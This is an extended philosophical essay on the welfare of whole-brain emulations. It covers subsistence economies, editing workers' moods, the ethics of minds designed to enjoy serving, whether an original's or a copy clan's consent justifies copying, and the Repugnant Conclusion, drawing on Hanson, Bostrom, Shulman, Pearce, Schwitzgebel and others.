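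To show where this could lead, Alexander describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks run by algorithms replace its human shareholders. Eventually the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other companies of the same kind, instead of into cars for people to drive. The economy keeps growing, but nobody is left to benefit from it. Alexander bases the scenario on his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, who, he says, doesn't regard it as a dystopia.

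Bostrom had raised a similar fear in "The Future of Human Evolution". Peter McCluskey describes two of the paper's scenarios on his blog, Bayesian Investor. In one, people have to work nearly all the time for their copies or descendants to make up a significant share of the future population. In the other, they hand over one mental task after another to more efficient software until nothing we value is left. Bostrom uses the phrase "Disneyland without children" for a future full of activity but with nobody whose existence we would value.

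In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that pleasure and pain might disappear before consciousness does, because a complex artificial mind may be better motivated by something else, such as an explicit ranking of outcomes. He thinks unconscious workers are most likely if other kinds of AI do the work, but emulations could also become unconscious through a long series of modifications. Unlike Anna's copies, whose lives are bad, unconscious workers would have no welfare at all, so any number of them would add no value to the world for anyone who judges it by welfare.

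McCluskey is less worried. He expects the first emulations to keep whatever we value, and points out that biological evolution could slowly produce the same losses even without emulations. He thinks designers could make minds that enjoy work without giving up much that matters. He suspects that much of the unpleasantness of work comes from careers requiring us to plan further ahead than evolution prepared us to, and he would gladly alter his own mind to be more comfortable with such planning.

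He takes gradual loss more seriously. He would be tempted to give up a millionth of the features he cares about if doing so doubled the rest, and then tempted to do it again, though no single step would look like the one at which he disappeared. He already relies on a GPS to navigate and might one day let an AI write his blog.

How quickly competition removed a feature would depend on how much the feature reduced copying. Suppose two lineages start out equal in number, and one keeps a feature that leaves it with 10 per cent fewer copies than its rival after each round of copying. Its rival outnumbers it a hundred to one after 44 rounds, which would take less than four years at one round a month, roughly the growth rate Hanson expects. If the reduction is only 0.1 per cent, reaching that ratio takes about 4,600 rounds, or more than 380 years. Free evenings would reduce copying a lot, so they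 would disappear early. The ability to enjoy things may reduce it very little, in which case emulations would have a long time to notice that they were losing it.

McCluskey also suggests that emulations might put off having fun until they had turned all the nearby matter into efficient computers and sent probes to the rest of the universe. They would then have no good reason to work and could devote all their resources to enjoying themselves. He thinks this could fail if they had to go on defending themselves against hostile neighbours, or if there were always some further improvement to make. They might also have discarded the instructions for valuing fun, because even a tiny saving adds up over enough rounds of copying. He is fairly hopeful that a global agreement could prevent this loss, since keeping the instructions would take so few resources.

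## Could editing the workers' feelings make their lives good?

If an emulation's mood is a setting in its software, someone might be able to make it enjoy its work without shortening its hours or raising its pay. A population at economic subsistence could then, in principle, be very happy.

Affect editing means changing how pleasant or unpleasant an emulation's experience feels without changing its circumstances. It could be much cheaper than improving those circumstances. Anna, the emulated lawyer who dreads her work, costs $12,000 a year to run and would need $20,000 to work hours short enough to make her life neutral. Suppose engineers spend $10 million finding an edit that raises her score for each working hour from −2 to 2. She still works 12 hours, but her day is now worth 44 points, the same as Ruth's, instead of −4. Her edited brain needs about as much computing as before, and if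 a million copies use the edit, developing it costs $10 per copy.

### Editing a brain that nobody understands

Engineers could emulate a brain without knowing how it thinks, but they would then find it hard to edit precisely. A scan would not show them which connections make a worker find contracts tedious. Alexander compares Hanson's "tweaks" to emulated minds with the changes someone can make to a web page without knowing how to write one, such as poking around to find the background colour and changing it. He expects many of the tweaks to imitate psychiatric drugs.

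Existing drugs are not an encouraging model. The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering and then make people far happier than anyone is today. In BLTC's 2008 talk *Superhappiness*, he says that antidepressants often don't work and can trigger mania in people who are genetically prone to it. Manic people may feel wonderful, but they lose the critical judgement that a job like a lawyer's requires. He also mentions that mice given extra copies of a brain receptor became cleverer but also chronically more sensitive to pain. An employer who made a similar change to raise workers' output might never notice how it made them feel.

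Digital drugs would have some advantages over real ones. As Alexander points out, an emulation has no body to suffer side effects, and engineers could change just one small region of the brain. They could also test the change on thousands of copies and reload any that died. There may be suitable regions to target, since Pearce cites research that locates the most intense pleasure in rats in two tiny areas of the brain.

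However, the testing could cause a lot of suffering. Testing each of 1,000 settings on 1,000 copies for a day would add up to more than 2,700 years of experience, some of it probably horrible. Researchers might also misread the results. In the experiments with the electrified rod, brain stimulation made rats seek out something that hurt them. An edit that affected Anna the same way would make her eager to work as a lawyer, but she would still be miserable.

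Crude edits will probably come long before precise ones. The crude ones might relieve panic or severe depression, but it would be much harder to make a 12-hour day pleasant without lowering the quality of the work.

### Happiness that still guides behaviour

The crudest way to make an emulation happy would be wireheading, or stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. But a worker who feels the same bliss whatever happens has no reason to finish a contract. Pearce's alternative is motivation by gradients of well-being. People would still feel better when things went well and worse when they went badly, but their worst feelings would be milder pleasures instead of pain.

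The simplest version adds the same amount to every experience:

new score = old score + k

Suppose Anna catches the mistakes in her contracts in three out of every four working hours, and those hours score −1. In the fourth, she misses one and her boss complains, so that hour scores −5. Her average is still −2, as before. If k is 5, the good hours score 4 and the bad ones 0. She still gains four points by catching a mistake, but even her worst hours are no longer unpleasant. The score for each free hour rises from 5 to 10, and the whole day is worth 76 points.

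Pearce thinks people could keep most of their preferences under such a change. Someone who prefers Beethoven to Brahms would still prefer Beethoven, but would enjoy both more. Boredom could still prompt people to find something more interesting to do, without being unpleasant. He would want his friends to be less happy if he were run over by a bus, but he wouldn't want them to suffer.

If this worked, it would answer much of Bostrom's worry that the best workers might be anxious, because an edited worker could be just as alert to mistakes without feeling bad. But Pearce offers no experiment showing that a brain's choices depend only on differences in pleasure. Fear might hold people's attention partly because it is unpleasant. Even in theory, adding a constant would also change Anna's choice about whether to go on living. Being paused or dead would still score 0, so she would have much more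 reason to live than before. Employers might like that, since it would make her less likely to switch herself off.

Pearce expects selection to favour happier people once parents can choose their children's genes. He argues that few depressed parents want depressed children and that cheerful children are more rewarding to raise. But lenders who pay for copies would prefer cheerful workers only if those workers earned them more. Pearce also doubts that emulations would feel anything, so his views give limited support to the hope of making them happy.

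### Who would control the setting?

Workers who controlled their own moods could be happy at almost no cost. Alexander thinks that if emulations had access to their own reward centres, questions about leisure would become irrelevant. But some workers would turn the pleasure up until they no longer cared about work, and they would soon be unable to pay for their hardware. The remaining workers would be those who used the control sparingly or had asked someone else to lock it.

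A copy clan could be more careful by trying a setting on one member for a subjective year, which takes less than nine hours at a thousand times human speed, before offering it to everyone. Because members are so alike, a setting that suits one should suit most of them. A clan that cared about its members would choose the happiest setting it could afford, but in a Malthusian economy that setting might not make them very happy.

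For example, suppose the edit that raises Anna's enjoyment also makes her less afraid of mistakes, so that she drafts 2 per cent fewer contracts. Competition has left lawyers a margin of 1 per cent over their running costs:

| | Yearly income | Left after $12,000 running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the happier setting | $12,120 | $120 |
| Only Anna uses it | $11,878 | −$122 |
| Everyone must use it | $12,120 | $120 |

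If Anna uses the setting alone, she can't pay for her hardware, and a less happy lawyer takes her place. If the law makes every lawyer use it, their clients spend the same total on 2 per cent fewer contracts, so the price of each contract rises by about 2 per cent and the lawyers earn what they did before. Each lawyer also gains 48 points of welfare a day. If the edit left Anna's fear intact, her extra enjoyment would make her more productive, and competition would spread the edit without any law.

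Cheating would pay, but far less than in Hanson's example of John Smith and the minimum wage. A lawyer who secretly used the old setting would earn about $12,367 and keep $367 instead of $120. Someone running a million copies would still gain $247 million a year.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests how a government could enforce rules of this kind. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor privately owned computers that can run minds. A digital mind could inspect these computers, report any crimes it found, and then discard its other memories to protect the owner's secrets. They also want to regulate reproduction, to prevent the creation of minds that would have bad lives because of their treatment or their own makeup.

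Inspectors would need to know how an emulation felt, and its owner would have reasons to mislead them. Bradley and Saad point out in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that a company gains more from hiding an emulation's suffering than from ending it. They also doubt that customers would pay for emulations to be happy, since many people buy cheap meat instead of meat from animals that lived well.

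Alexander worries most about employers who control their workers' reward centres. Hanson expects little slavery among emulations, but Alexander replies that someone whose boss can switch their pleasure on and off is much more abject than a slave. This control, combined with the digital stimulants he imagines, could leave workers with no wish to think about anything except their task.

An employer could use pleasure as a reward, giving Anna a burst of it for each contract and withholding it when she was slow. To motivate her, the employer needs her to feel better with the reward than without it. Scores of 4 and 0 provide the same difference as scores of −1 and −5. If Pearce is right about gradients, employers neither lose nor gain by choosing the happier pair. A law requiring it would therefore burden them little, but without a law or a kind employer, Anna might never get it.

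### Would the edited life be good?

Hedonists should welcome any edit that makes Anna feel better, rather than just report feeling better. For them, it makes no difference whether her pleasure comes from a holiday or a change in her software.

Desire theorists have less reason to think that editing the workers' feelings would make their lives good. If engineers raise Anna's mood and leave her other desires alone, they satisfy her desire to feel better. But if she also wants to be with her original's husband, she still can't be. Engineers could remove that desire too, which would leave her with fewer frustrated desires. Whether that helps her depends on whether the desires that count are the ones she had before the edit or the ones she has after it. She might have been horrified beforehand at the prospect of no longer missing him, but she would be glad of it afterwards.

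On an objective list, pleasure is only one of several goods, and editing adds it without giving Anna children, freedom or evenings off. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point with his experience machine, an imaginary device that can give people any experience they like. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we care about more than our experiences.

Pearce replies that a higher baseline mood needn't cut anyone off from reality. He notes that the happiest people today tend to have the fullest social lives, while depressed people are often isolated. On this point, his reply works for Anna. A mathematician who enjoys a real proof more than before isn't deluded, unlike one who only feels as if she has proved a theorem. Anna's contracts and colleagues would likewise be as real after the edit as before.

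*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) suggests that making someone happy about being a servant might harm them further, because happiness is the wrong response to losing autonomy. On that view, an edit that made Anna delighted with unfair treatment could leave her worse off, even though she felt much better.

### Minds made to enjoy serving

Bostrom grants that a world of constantly pleased workers might still be deeply objectionable. One reason might be that nobody should make minds to serve others, even if those minds love serving. Philosophers have debated this mainly in relation to robots and artificial intelligence, but most of the arguments also apply to emulations.

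Steve Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends making such servants. (He is not the Petersen who wrote about the golfer.) He imagines a robot as intelligent as a person that comes to your house hoping to wash your clothes, because it finds the smell of clean laundry as rewarding as humans find an orgasm. Petersen thinks slavery is always wrong, but he defines it as forcing someone to work against their will, and this robot wants to work. He points out that retrievers love to fetch because people bred them to, and that it isn't cruel to let them.

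Critics reply that if this is acceptable, it must also be acceptable to engineer humans who love drudgery, like the lower castes in *Brave New World*. Petersen finds it surprisingly hard to say why that would be wrong. If servants designed to love laundry can choose their own ends, they choose laundry, and letting them do it respects their choice. If the alternative was to create nobody, each servant adds a contented life to the world without taking the place of someone who could have enjoyed philosophy. Anyone who thinks that adding such a simple life makes the world worse would have to say the same about the birth of a dolphin.

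Another of Petersen's replies counts against editing emulations. Followers of Aristotle might object that humans have a natural way of flourishing and that it is wrong to engineer people away from it. Petersen answers that robots have no such nature, because their designers decide what they are for. But an emulation is a working copy of a human mind, so if a human needs friends, play and love to flourish, an emulation probably does too.

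Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) object in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that a willing servant may lack self-respect. Their example is a talking cow from Douglas Adams's comic novels that cheerfully recommends parts of its body to diners and then kills itself to provide their steaks. The cow has a mind as good as the diners', yet it values its life less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its creators, who gave it the intelligence to understand its own worth but not the ability to appreciate it.

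Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, grants that a classical utilitarian would probably approve of a world full of delighted servants. To show that self-respect matters for its own sake, he asks readers to imagine the cow exactly as it is, except that it recognises its own value. He thinks this change makes the universe better, even apart from its consequences. He admits that this can't persuade anyone who doesn't share the intuition, so a committed hedonist can disagree.

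The objection doesn't apply to everyone who enjoys humble work. Schwitzgebel describes Cam, a university cafeteria cleaner who enjoys his job and his weekend motorcycle rides. Cam would quit if conditions became bad enough, and he wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it. An emulated lawyer whose mood had been edited could be like Cam if she could still refuse unfair demands. She would be more like the cow if the edit made her welcome any treatment that suited her employer.

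Bales objects that willing servants aren't autonomous, meaning they don't govern themselves. He focuses on servants whose only basic desire is to serve. Such a servant vacuums because a human wants a clean room and cooks because a human wants to eat, so all its desires depend on someone else's. He compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who wears, cooks and does whatever her husband prefers, but who, unlike the servant, still has some desires of her own.

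This part of Bales's argument doesn't apply to a lawyer who enjoys law for its own sake. But he also thinks it matters where desires come from. He uses Alfred Mele's example of two graduate students, Ann and Beth. Ann is hard-working by temperament. Beth isn't, until the dean hypnotises her to be just like Ann. They then have much the same desires, but Beth's aren't her own in the way that Ann's are. Ruth is like Ann if she has always enjoyed contracts, while Anna is like Beth if an employer made her enjoy them without asking her.

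Schwitzgebel argues that creating a contented servant can be wrong even if the servant would never otherwise have existed. He gives the example of a couple who have a child only because they plan to kill it painlessly when it is nine and spend the money on something else. The parents act wrongly, even though the child might have nine happy years and would not otherwise have lived. Bales adds that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off, as when a husband secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier. He concludes that there are strong reasons against creating willing servants, but that other reasons might outweigh them.

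Even people who accept these objections may not want a legal ban. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argues that creating artificial servants with humanlike moral status should not be a crime even if it is immoral, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile.

### An emulation shaped for its makers' purposes

Petersen's laundry robot loves its work from the moment it exists. Bradley and Saad doubt that anyone could make an emulation that way, and they tell the story of Emma to show what might happen instead. In 2080 a company called OpenMind builds her by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is incoherent at first, so engineers adjust her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mental state resembles dreaming or psychosis. After roughly another million years, she can think clearly.

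OpenMind then trains her to want what it wants. It makes her believe she has escaped, watches what she does, and, if it dislikes the result, erases her memory and alters her mind. Its automated methods repeatedly make her anxious or afraid when she has thoughts the company doesn't want, until she stops having them. She comes to hold her new values deeply, and they feel authentic to her. The company finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just napped and is back from a nice holiday. By the time she goes on sale, she and her copies have spent about ten billion subjective years in testing.

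Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, including deceiving, brainwashing, confining and exploiting her. They don't think giving her a lot of pleasure afterwards would make up for this. A colleague who got you a pay rise isn't entitled to punch you in the nose, even if the rise did you more good than the punch does harm. Making later copies happy doesn't compensate the earlier ones that suffered and were deleted. OpenMind can't appeal to Emma's consent either, because it shaped her mind before she could give it.

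Bradley and Saad say that Emma's story isn't a forecast, and Hanson's emulations would mostly avoid her fate. An emulation made from one person's scan could think from the start, and employers who could find a willing person to scan would have little need to retrain anyone. But if companies had to discover affect edits by trial and error, they might treat their test copies much as OpenMind treats Emma. A hedonist could accept a million miserable years of testing if it gave billions of later workers better lives. Bradley and Saad would reply that those workers' happiness doesn't compensate the copies that suffered for it.

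### Does it matter how a worker became content?

Suppose three lawyers each have a day worth 44 points. Ruth already enjoyed contracts before she was scanned, and employers selected her. Anna disliked contracts until an engineer edited her. Engineers designed Clara from scratch to enjoy them. A hedonist would consider their lives equally good and would otherwise care only about how much suffering it took to produce them.

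Anna's case is the hardest to defend if nobody asked her. Petersen excludes it from his argument because he thinks it is plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires that they would have rejected. If she understood the edit and chose it freely, it would be much more like taking medicine for depression. But her choice would be less free if refusing meant losing her hardware because she couldn't compete with edited rivals.

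Nobody has tampered with Ruth's feelings, so selecting her avoids the objection about Beth. Schwitzgebel and Garza would add that a mature person should have had time to explore other values before settling on her own. Ruth had that chance as a human, and every copy of her remembers it. But if Ruth is too meek to object to bad treatment, her copies will be too. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant person could copy themselves into an enormous exploited underclass, and that consent does not reliably protect against this.

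Petersen is writing about minds like Clara. Bostrom and Shulman agree with him that giving a new mind particular motives is not generally wrong. They think its designers should make it likely to approve of being created, but should not create it if it is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. Schwitzgebel and Garza would also want Clara to have a real chance to change her mind about contracts.

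In practice, employers would be more likely to copy Anna and edit the copy before it woke. They could say that the copy is a new person who has always liked contracts, so nobody's desires have been overridden. But she would remember years of disliking them, along with the rest of Anna's life. She would be much more like Beth after the hypnosis than like a robot designed from scratch, which gives the original Anna a reason to ask what her copies will be like before she agrees to be copied.

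## Does the consent of the original, or of the copy clan, justify the copying?

A person about to copy herself can come much closer than any parent to asking the new person whether it wants to exist, because the copy will wake up with her memories, her tastes and her opinion of the terms she has just accepted. If she agrees on the copy's behalf to its wages, its hours and how its life will end, nobody else seems to have a better right to object.

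### The case for letting the original decide

Parents have to guess at a child's temperament, but Anna knows whether her copy will get lonely or mind taking orders. Hanson expects emulations to watch older copies of themselves doing the same jobs, so she may also know much about the copy's future. The copy will share her values, so she is unlikely to accept terms that it would find outrageous.

In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson describes a copy so like its original that someone might have to tell it that it is the copy. Anna therefore also has something at stake. If she goes to sleep before the copying, she may wake up as the copy, and people are usually careful about agreeing to terms they will have to live under.

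Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that emulations could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay to live. In Hanson's view, originals who accept such terms show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer self. If parents may create children who never agreed to anything, a person seems to have a stronger justification for accepting a hard life on behalf of someone exactly like herself.

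### One holiday and 999 working days

Suppose Anna makes 999 copies of herself every morning. She takes the day off, while the copies draft contracts for 12 hours and then end. On the scale used earlier, her 16 waking hours of holiday score 5 each, for a total of 80. Each copy works 12 hours at −2, for a total of −24. The thousand of them together have a day worth

80 − (999 × 24) = −23,896

Whether Anna would agree to this depends on how much she cares about a copy's day. Let c be the weight she gives it, where 1 means that it counts as much as her own day and 0 means that it doesn't count. Leaving aside what the copies earn for her, she comes out ahead if

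80 − (999 × 24 × c) > 0

which is true when c is less than about 1/300. If she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as any of the thousand, she should refuse, because she almost certainly faces a bad day. If she expects to be the one on holiday, she can care a little about her copies and still agree. Her agreement might therefore mean that she doesn't expect the bad days to be hers, rather than that the days are good. Ruth, whose copies enjoy the work and have days worth 24 points, can agree on either assumption.

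The next morning a thousand people wake up remembering that they agreed to the plan. Then 999 of them learn that they will work instead of taking the holiday that still seemed possible when they agreed.

Someone who agrees to a fair lottery and loses has still consented to it. Alexander describes copies who pool their retirement savings and then all disappear except one, chosen at random. The survivor retires on thousands of times what it could have saved alone. The losers risked their own lives, so if they joined freely and the draw was honest, nobody cheated them. Anna's plan is like this only if she might have been one of the workers. If the holiday always goes to the emulation on her present hardware, and she thinks of that one as herself, she has put only other people's days at risk.

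Fixing the winner also makes Anna a worse judge of the bargain. She would remember only her own holidays, much as Hanson's plumber remembers 20 years of two-hour days. After a year, she would still know her copies' minds very well but would have no recent experience of their work. If a random draw each evening instead decided which of the thousand went on to the next day, she would remember about one holiday every three years, and her agreement the next morning would mean much more.

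Even if the draw was fair, whether the copy consented depends on whether it is the same person as last night's Anna. If it is, it gave its own consent. If it is someone else, Anna consented on another person's behalf, which we normally allow only when that person can't decide, and only for their benefit. But even if they are the same person, people can change their minds. By noon a copy might want to stop, just as a volunteer can leave a medical trial halfway through, whatever she signed at the start.

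Bostrom and Shulman propose that nobody should use a digital mind for work without its informed consent, if it can give it. An employer could easily check for consent when the copies wake by asking one of them. All 999 start in the same state, so they should give the same answer if they hear the same question in the same surroundings. By noon they would have had different experiences, and the employer would have to ask each one.

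### Is ending like forgetting a party?

Hanson compares a copy that wants to back out because it is about to end to someone who takes a drug at the start of a party, knowing that it will keep them from remembering the evening. Towards the end of the party, they could think that they are about to die, since the person who wakes up tomorrow won't remember being them, or that they will go on tomorrow and just won't remember tonight. In a longer talk, Hanson imagines the first attitude leading a copy to fight and rebel. He expects short-term copies to take the second.

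The comparison is fairly persuasive for a copy that lasts an hour, which loses about as much as the party-goer does, but weaker for a copy that has run for a year and made friends its original has never met.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, connects this attitude with the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of survival. Parfit thought what matters is whether someone in the future is psychologically connected to you, for instance by remembering your life, not whether they are strictly you. Shulman also cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

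As Shulman points out, the survey asked only about people who come after you. The Anna who returns from her holiday doesn't come after the working copy. Both continue the Anna of the night before, so they are more like sisters. The party-goer at least wakes up with the hangover the next day, whereas nothing that happened to the copy at work affects the Anna who was at the beach.

A simpler problem with the party comparison is that people go to parties to enjoy themselves. A patient who had an operation without anaesthetic and then took the same drug would forget the pain but would still have felt it. So even if ending is no worse than forgetting, Anna's copies have 12 unpleasant hours.

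Hanson predicts the relaxed attitude because it helps copies get along and because a competitive world selects for it, but he doesn't defend it as philosophically correct. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who has written a paper with Hanson, doubted this prediction in Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016). If emulations are like humans, he wrote, they may not want a short life followed by a long, slow retirement. A commenter, apparently Hanson, replied that a culture can pressure people into "finding ways to be okay" with what it needs. But then copies would accept their endings whether or not those endings were bad for them, so their calm would be very weak evidence either way.

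### Who agrees, and who pays

Consent normally protects workers partly because employers need many people to give it. A firm that wants a million workers has to offer terms that a million people will accept. An employer of emulations can fill a million jobs by copying one person who accepts. If only one human in a million would agree to Anna's plan, a world of ten billion would still contain 10,000 volunteers. Alexander expects some emulations not to mind deletion, and thinks the economy will leave everyone else behind. A law requiring the original's consent would therefore prevent kidnapping but do little to improve the terms.

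Being unusual doesn't make a volunteer's consent invalid. People who choose to defuse bombs are also unusual, and we treat their consent as valid. But they risk their own lives and receive the pay themselves.

Suppose each of Anna's 999 copies earns ten cents a day more than it costs to run. The copies end each evening and can't spend the money, so Anna receives $99.90 a day for work she hasn't done. Few people would sympathize with a guardian who hired out a child, kept the wages, and said that the child would have agreed.

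She could use the money to retire the copies instead of ending them. Alexander calculates that this might be cheap. If running an emulation at normal speed costs $100 a year, running it at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents a year, which is what $10 earns at 1 per cent interest. The retired copy would experience about a week every 20 years. But at these prices the copy's whole working day costs only 27 cents, so a $10 pension would cost more than 36 times as much as the day. An employer who offered such pensions to short-term copies would soon lose out to one who deleted them.

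Longer-lived copies might start out in debt for their own hardware. To discourage them from defaulting on purpose, Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse to lend to anyone else in the same copy family. A copy that resented the debt could then escape it only by making its relatives unable to borrow. This is an ordinary debt if the copy is the same person as the original who agreed to it, but if the copy is a new person, the original has taken out a loan in someone else's name.

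Poverty is another reason to doubt the original's consent. The lawyers who make the first copies in the earlier example earn $100,000 a year, so hunger doesn't force them to agree. But once wages have fallen, Anna might agree only because she would otherwise lose her hardware. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* predicts that people facing starvation would even accept experiments on their minds if someone promised not to leave them in abject pain. Banning such a bargain could make Anna worse off unless she had a better alternative. Still, her consent under those conditions would show only that she prefers copying to losing her hardware.

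### Copying and having children

Hanson writes that an emulation deciding whether to make a copy is much like a parent deciding whether to have a child. Both weigh the cost, how the new person would live, and how much they would value having someone like themselves around. Most of us think having children is usually fine, although no child consents to being born. It would be odd to hold copying to a higher standard, since the copy's original has at least been asked.

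The philosopher Seana Shiffrin (1999) questions whether having children is as innocent as this assumes. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, she imagines a rich man who can't reach the people on a neighbouring island, so he drops gold on them from a plane. One piece, worth $5 million, breaks a man's arm. The injured man ends up better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man still wronged him. In her view, we may break an unconscious person's arm to rescue them from something worse, but not just to give them a benefit they could have managed without. She argues that parents do something similar, since every life contains serious harms and nobody would have suffered if the child had never existed.

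Some would reply that the child would have agreed. Shiffrin gives four reasons not to rely on this:

- Nobody suffers if the parents do nothing.
- The harms of life can be severe.
- A person can't escape from life without a high cost.
- The parents' guess about what the child would accept isn't based on what that particular child is like.

Copying shares the first two problems. An emulation with a right to end its life painlessly might find it easier to escape, though it would still lose whatever it valued. Copying avoids the last problem almost entirely, because Anna bases her decision on exactly what her copy is like. So someone who accepts Shiffrin's argument has less reason to object to a copy than to a baby, if Anna has thought carefully about what the copy's days will be like.

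Shiffrin thinks that parents impose something on a child and may owe the child compensation for it, but she doesn't conclude that people should stop having children. Most parents spend years providing for their children, whereas Anna's short-term copies provide for her. The comparison with parents therefore supports an original who shares her savings with a new copy and helps it find work, but gives little support to one who makes 999 copies a day to pay for her holidays.

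### When the whole clan agrees

A copy clan could do more to protect its members than one original could. It could let each member veto further copies of themselves, which Hanson thinks would give members a stronger sense of owning their existence. He also expects emulations to trust their clans more than we trust our families, and he expects selection to favour personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves.

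Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. Such a clan could save one member's state at its most alert, run a new copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output several times over. The clan could also teach a million copies in different ways, keep those that learned best, and delete the rest.

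The members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted. Some might share Parfit's view of survival. Others might be like a soldier willing to die for her country, and would do it a hundred million times if another copy could take up her life's projects. Emulations who wanted to escape deletion would be less productive, and Shulman expects the superorganisms to outbid them for hardware.

He also thinks originals would have reason to make their copies more loyal. If Anna cares equally about two of her copies, she will want them to care equally about each other, and she could train them to do so. Her clan's later approval would then raise the same worry as the contentment of a worker whose maker designed it to enjoy serving.

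In one of Shulman's examples, two powers have weapons that can destroy each other. Either could strike first and win, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but he writes that for a superorganism it would be no worse than the "normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs", since new copies could soon run on hardware built with the spoils. The clan might approve of the war unanimously, but that wouldn't make the lost lives any less valuable, if they were good ones.

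Shulman had earlier been less sure that emulations would accept deletion. MinibearRex's *"Evicting" brain emulations* (2012) summarizes Shulman's 2008 post, in which he expected emulations to be unhappy, and possibly dangerous, under a system where newer models could displace and evict them.

Hanson doubts that clans would become so united. He argues on Overcoming Bias that copies assigned to different tasks would drift apart, and that keeping their values the same could be expensive. Contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same gains. Competition would still select for emulations that peacefully accept an agreed ending, but less strongly than a superorganism would select for devotion. This is a better setting for consent because members would keep their own interests, which a contract could protect. But those separate interests also mean that a clan can't assume it speaks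 for all its members.

Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that a clan's members are so alike that they should be better able to control their clan than members of other organisations are to control theirs. A commenter agrees that they are alike but thinks their interests could still diverge. In the commenter's example, a clan has to learn an important new technology. The most efficient plan might be for one member to learn it, and for the clan to then switch off the others and make new copies of that member. If every member had an equal say and an ordinary wish to live, they would vote against this plan. The commenter therefore expects the most efficient clans not to share control equally. The example is a good one because people with the same tastes and temperament can still disagree about which of them should be switched off.

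A clan's decisions also might not reflect what its members want. Hanson suggests that competitive clans might try to increase their profit or long-term influence by committing themselves to decision markets, in which traders bet on the results of each option. A clan could then go ahead with a plan because traders expected it to serve those goals, even if most members would have voted against it.

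### Treating a clan as one citizen

Several commenters in *Superintelligence 18* discuss making the clan the legal person. One calls it a "citizen unit", which could be a single emulation or a billion copies of her. Each unit would have a fixed number of votes, a guaranteed income and control of its own internal affairs. Making more copies would not increase its votes or guaranteed income, so a unit that made too many would mainly impoverish itself. A unit that chose badly might have to kill some of its members, but that would be its own concern.

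The discussion also includes a defence of dictatorial units, on the grounds that copies decided before they split how they would treat one another. If your copy enslaves you, the argument goes, it can only be because you are the sort of person who seizes control when you can. Having that character flaw is not the same as agreeing to be enslaved. Many people might cheat a stranger if the temptation were strong enough, but that doesn't entitle strangers to cheat them.

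Bostrom and Shulman make the more limited suggestion that related digital minds might share some rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or a reputation. This wouldn't require giving the group power over its members' lives.

The hardest problem for citizen units is what to do about members who want to leave. Copies become less alike over time, and some units might also include children. A critic in the discussion points out that the law would need a boundary between members who can't leave and may be killed, and members who can leave and may not be killed. It would also be hard to ban abuse within a unit that was allowed to kill. A threat of deletion, for example, might or might not count as abuse. And if someone commits herself in advance to a plan that benefits one copy and harms another, it is unclear whether the harmed copy, such as one of Anna's 999 workers,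 could appeal.

The supporter of citizen units proposes something like child protection services, which could move abused members to foster units. Members who had changed enough could also apply to form their own units. But each new unit would receive votes and an income, so the state would limit how many could form each year to keep their number from outgrowing the economy. Applicants who missed the quota could stay where they were, run extremely slowly or go into storage until a place opened. An emulation that stayed and ran at a thousand times human speed would experience a thousand years with its clan before the next year's quota.

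### Wronging nobody and doing good

Suppose Anna's plan avoided all these problems. She isn't poor, she knows from experience what the work is like, and the draw for the holiday is fair. Each copy agrees again when it wakes and can stop whenever it likes, but all of them carry on out of loyalty to the others. None of them seems to have grounds for complaint against Anna or the employer, but the day is still worth a total of −23,896 points for the thousand of them.

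If a thousand people volunteer for a painful medical experiment, their consent explains why the researchers don't wrong them, but it doesn't make the experiment hurt any less. If the experiment is worth doing, it is because of what the researchers might learn. Anna's plan would likewise need a benefit large enough to outweigh her copies' misery, and everyone's consent isn't such a benefit.

An outcome can also be good without consent. If a thief steals a copy of Ruth and sets it to work on contracts it enjoys, he wrongs her and probably the copy too, but the copy's day could still be worth 24 points. If Ruth refuses to be copied, she wrongs nobody, since the people she might have created don't exist. Yet 999 copies a day would have added 23,976 points of welfare. Someone who thinks her refusal makes the world worse has to argue that it is better for more people to exist if their lives are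 good, rather than appeal to what anyone agreed to.

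## Is this the Repugnant Conclusion made real?

On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare. Ruth's refusal to copy herself therefore leaves the world worse than it could have been, even though she wrongs nobody. If n people have lifetime welfare w₁, w₂ and so on, with zero as the neutral level, the value of the outcome is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = n × average welfare

Parfit called a version of this the Impersonal Total Principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains, it implies that enough extra people can make up for any loss in how well each person lives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit named the consequence the Repugnant Conclusion: however well ten billion or more people live, we can imagine a far bigger population that would be better, if nothing else differed, even though everyone in it had a life barely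 worth living.

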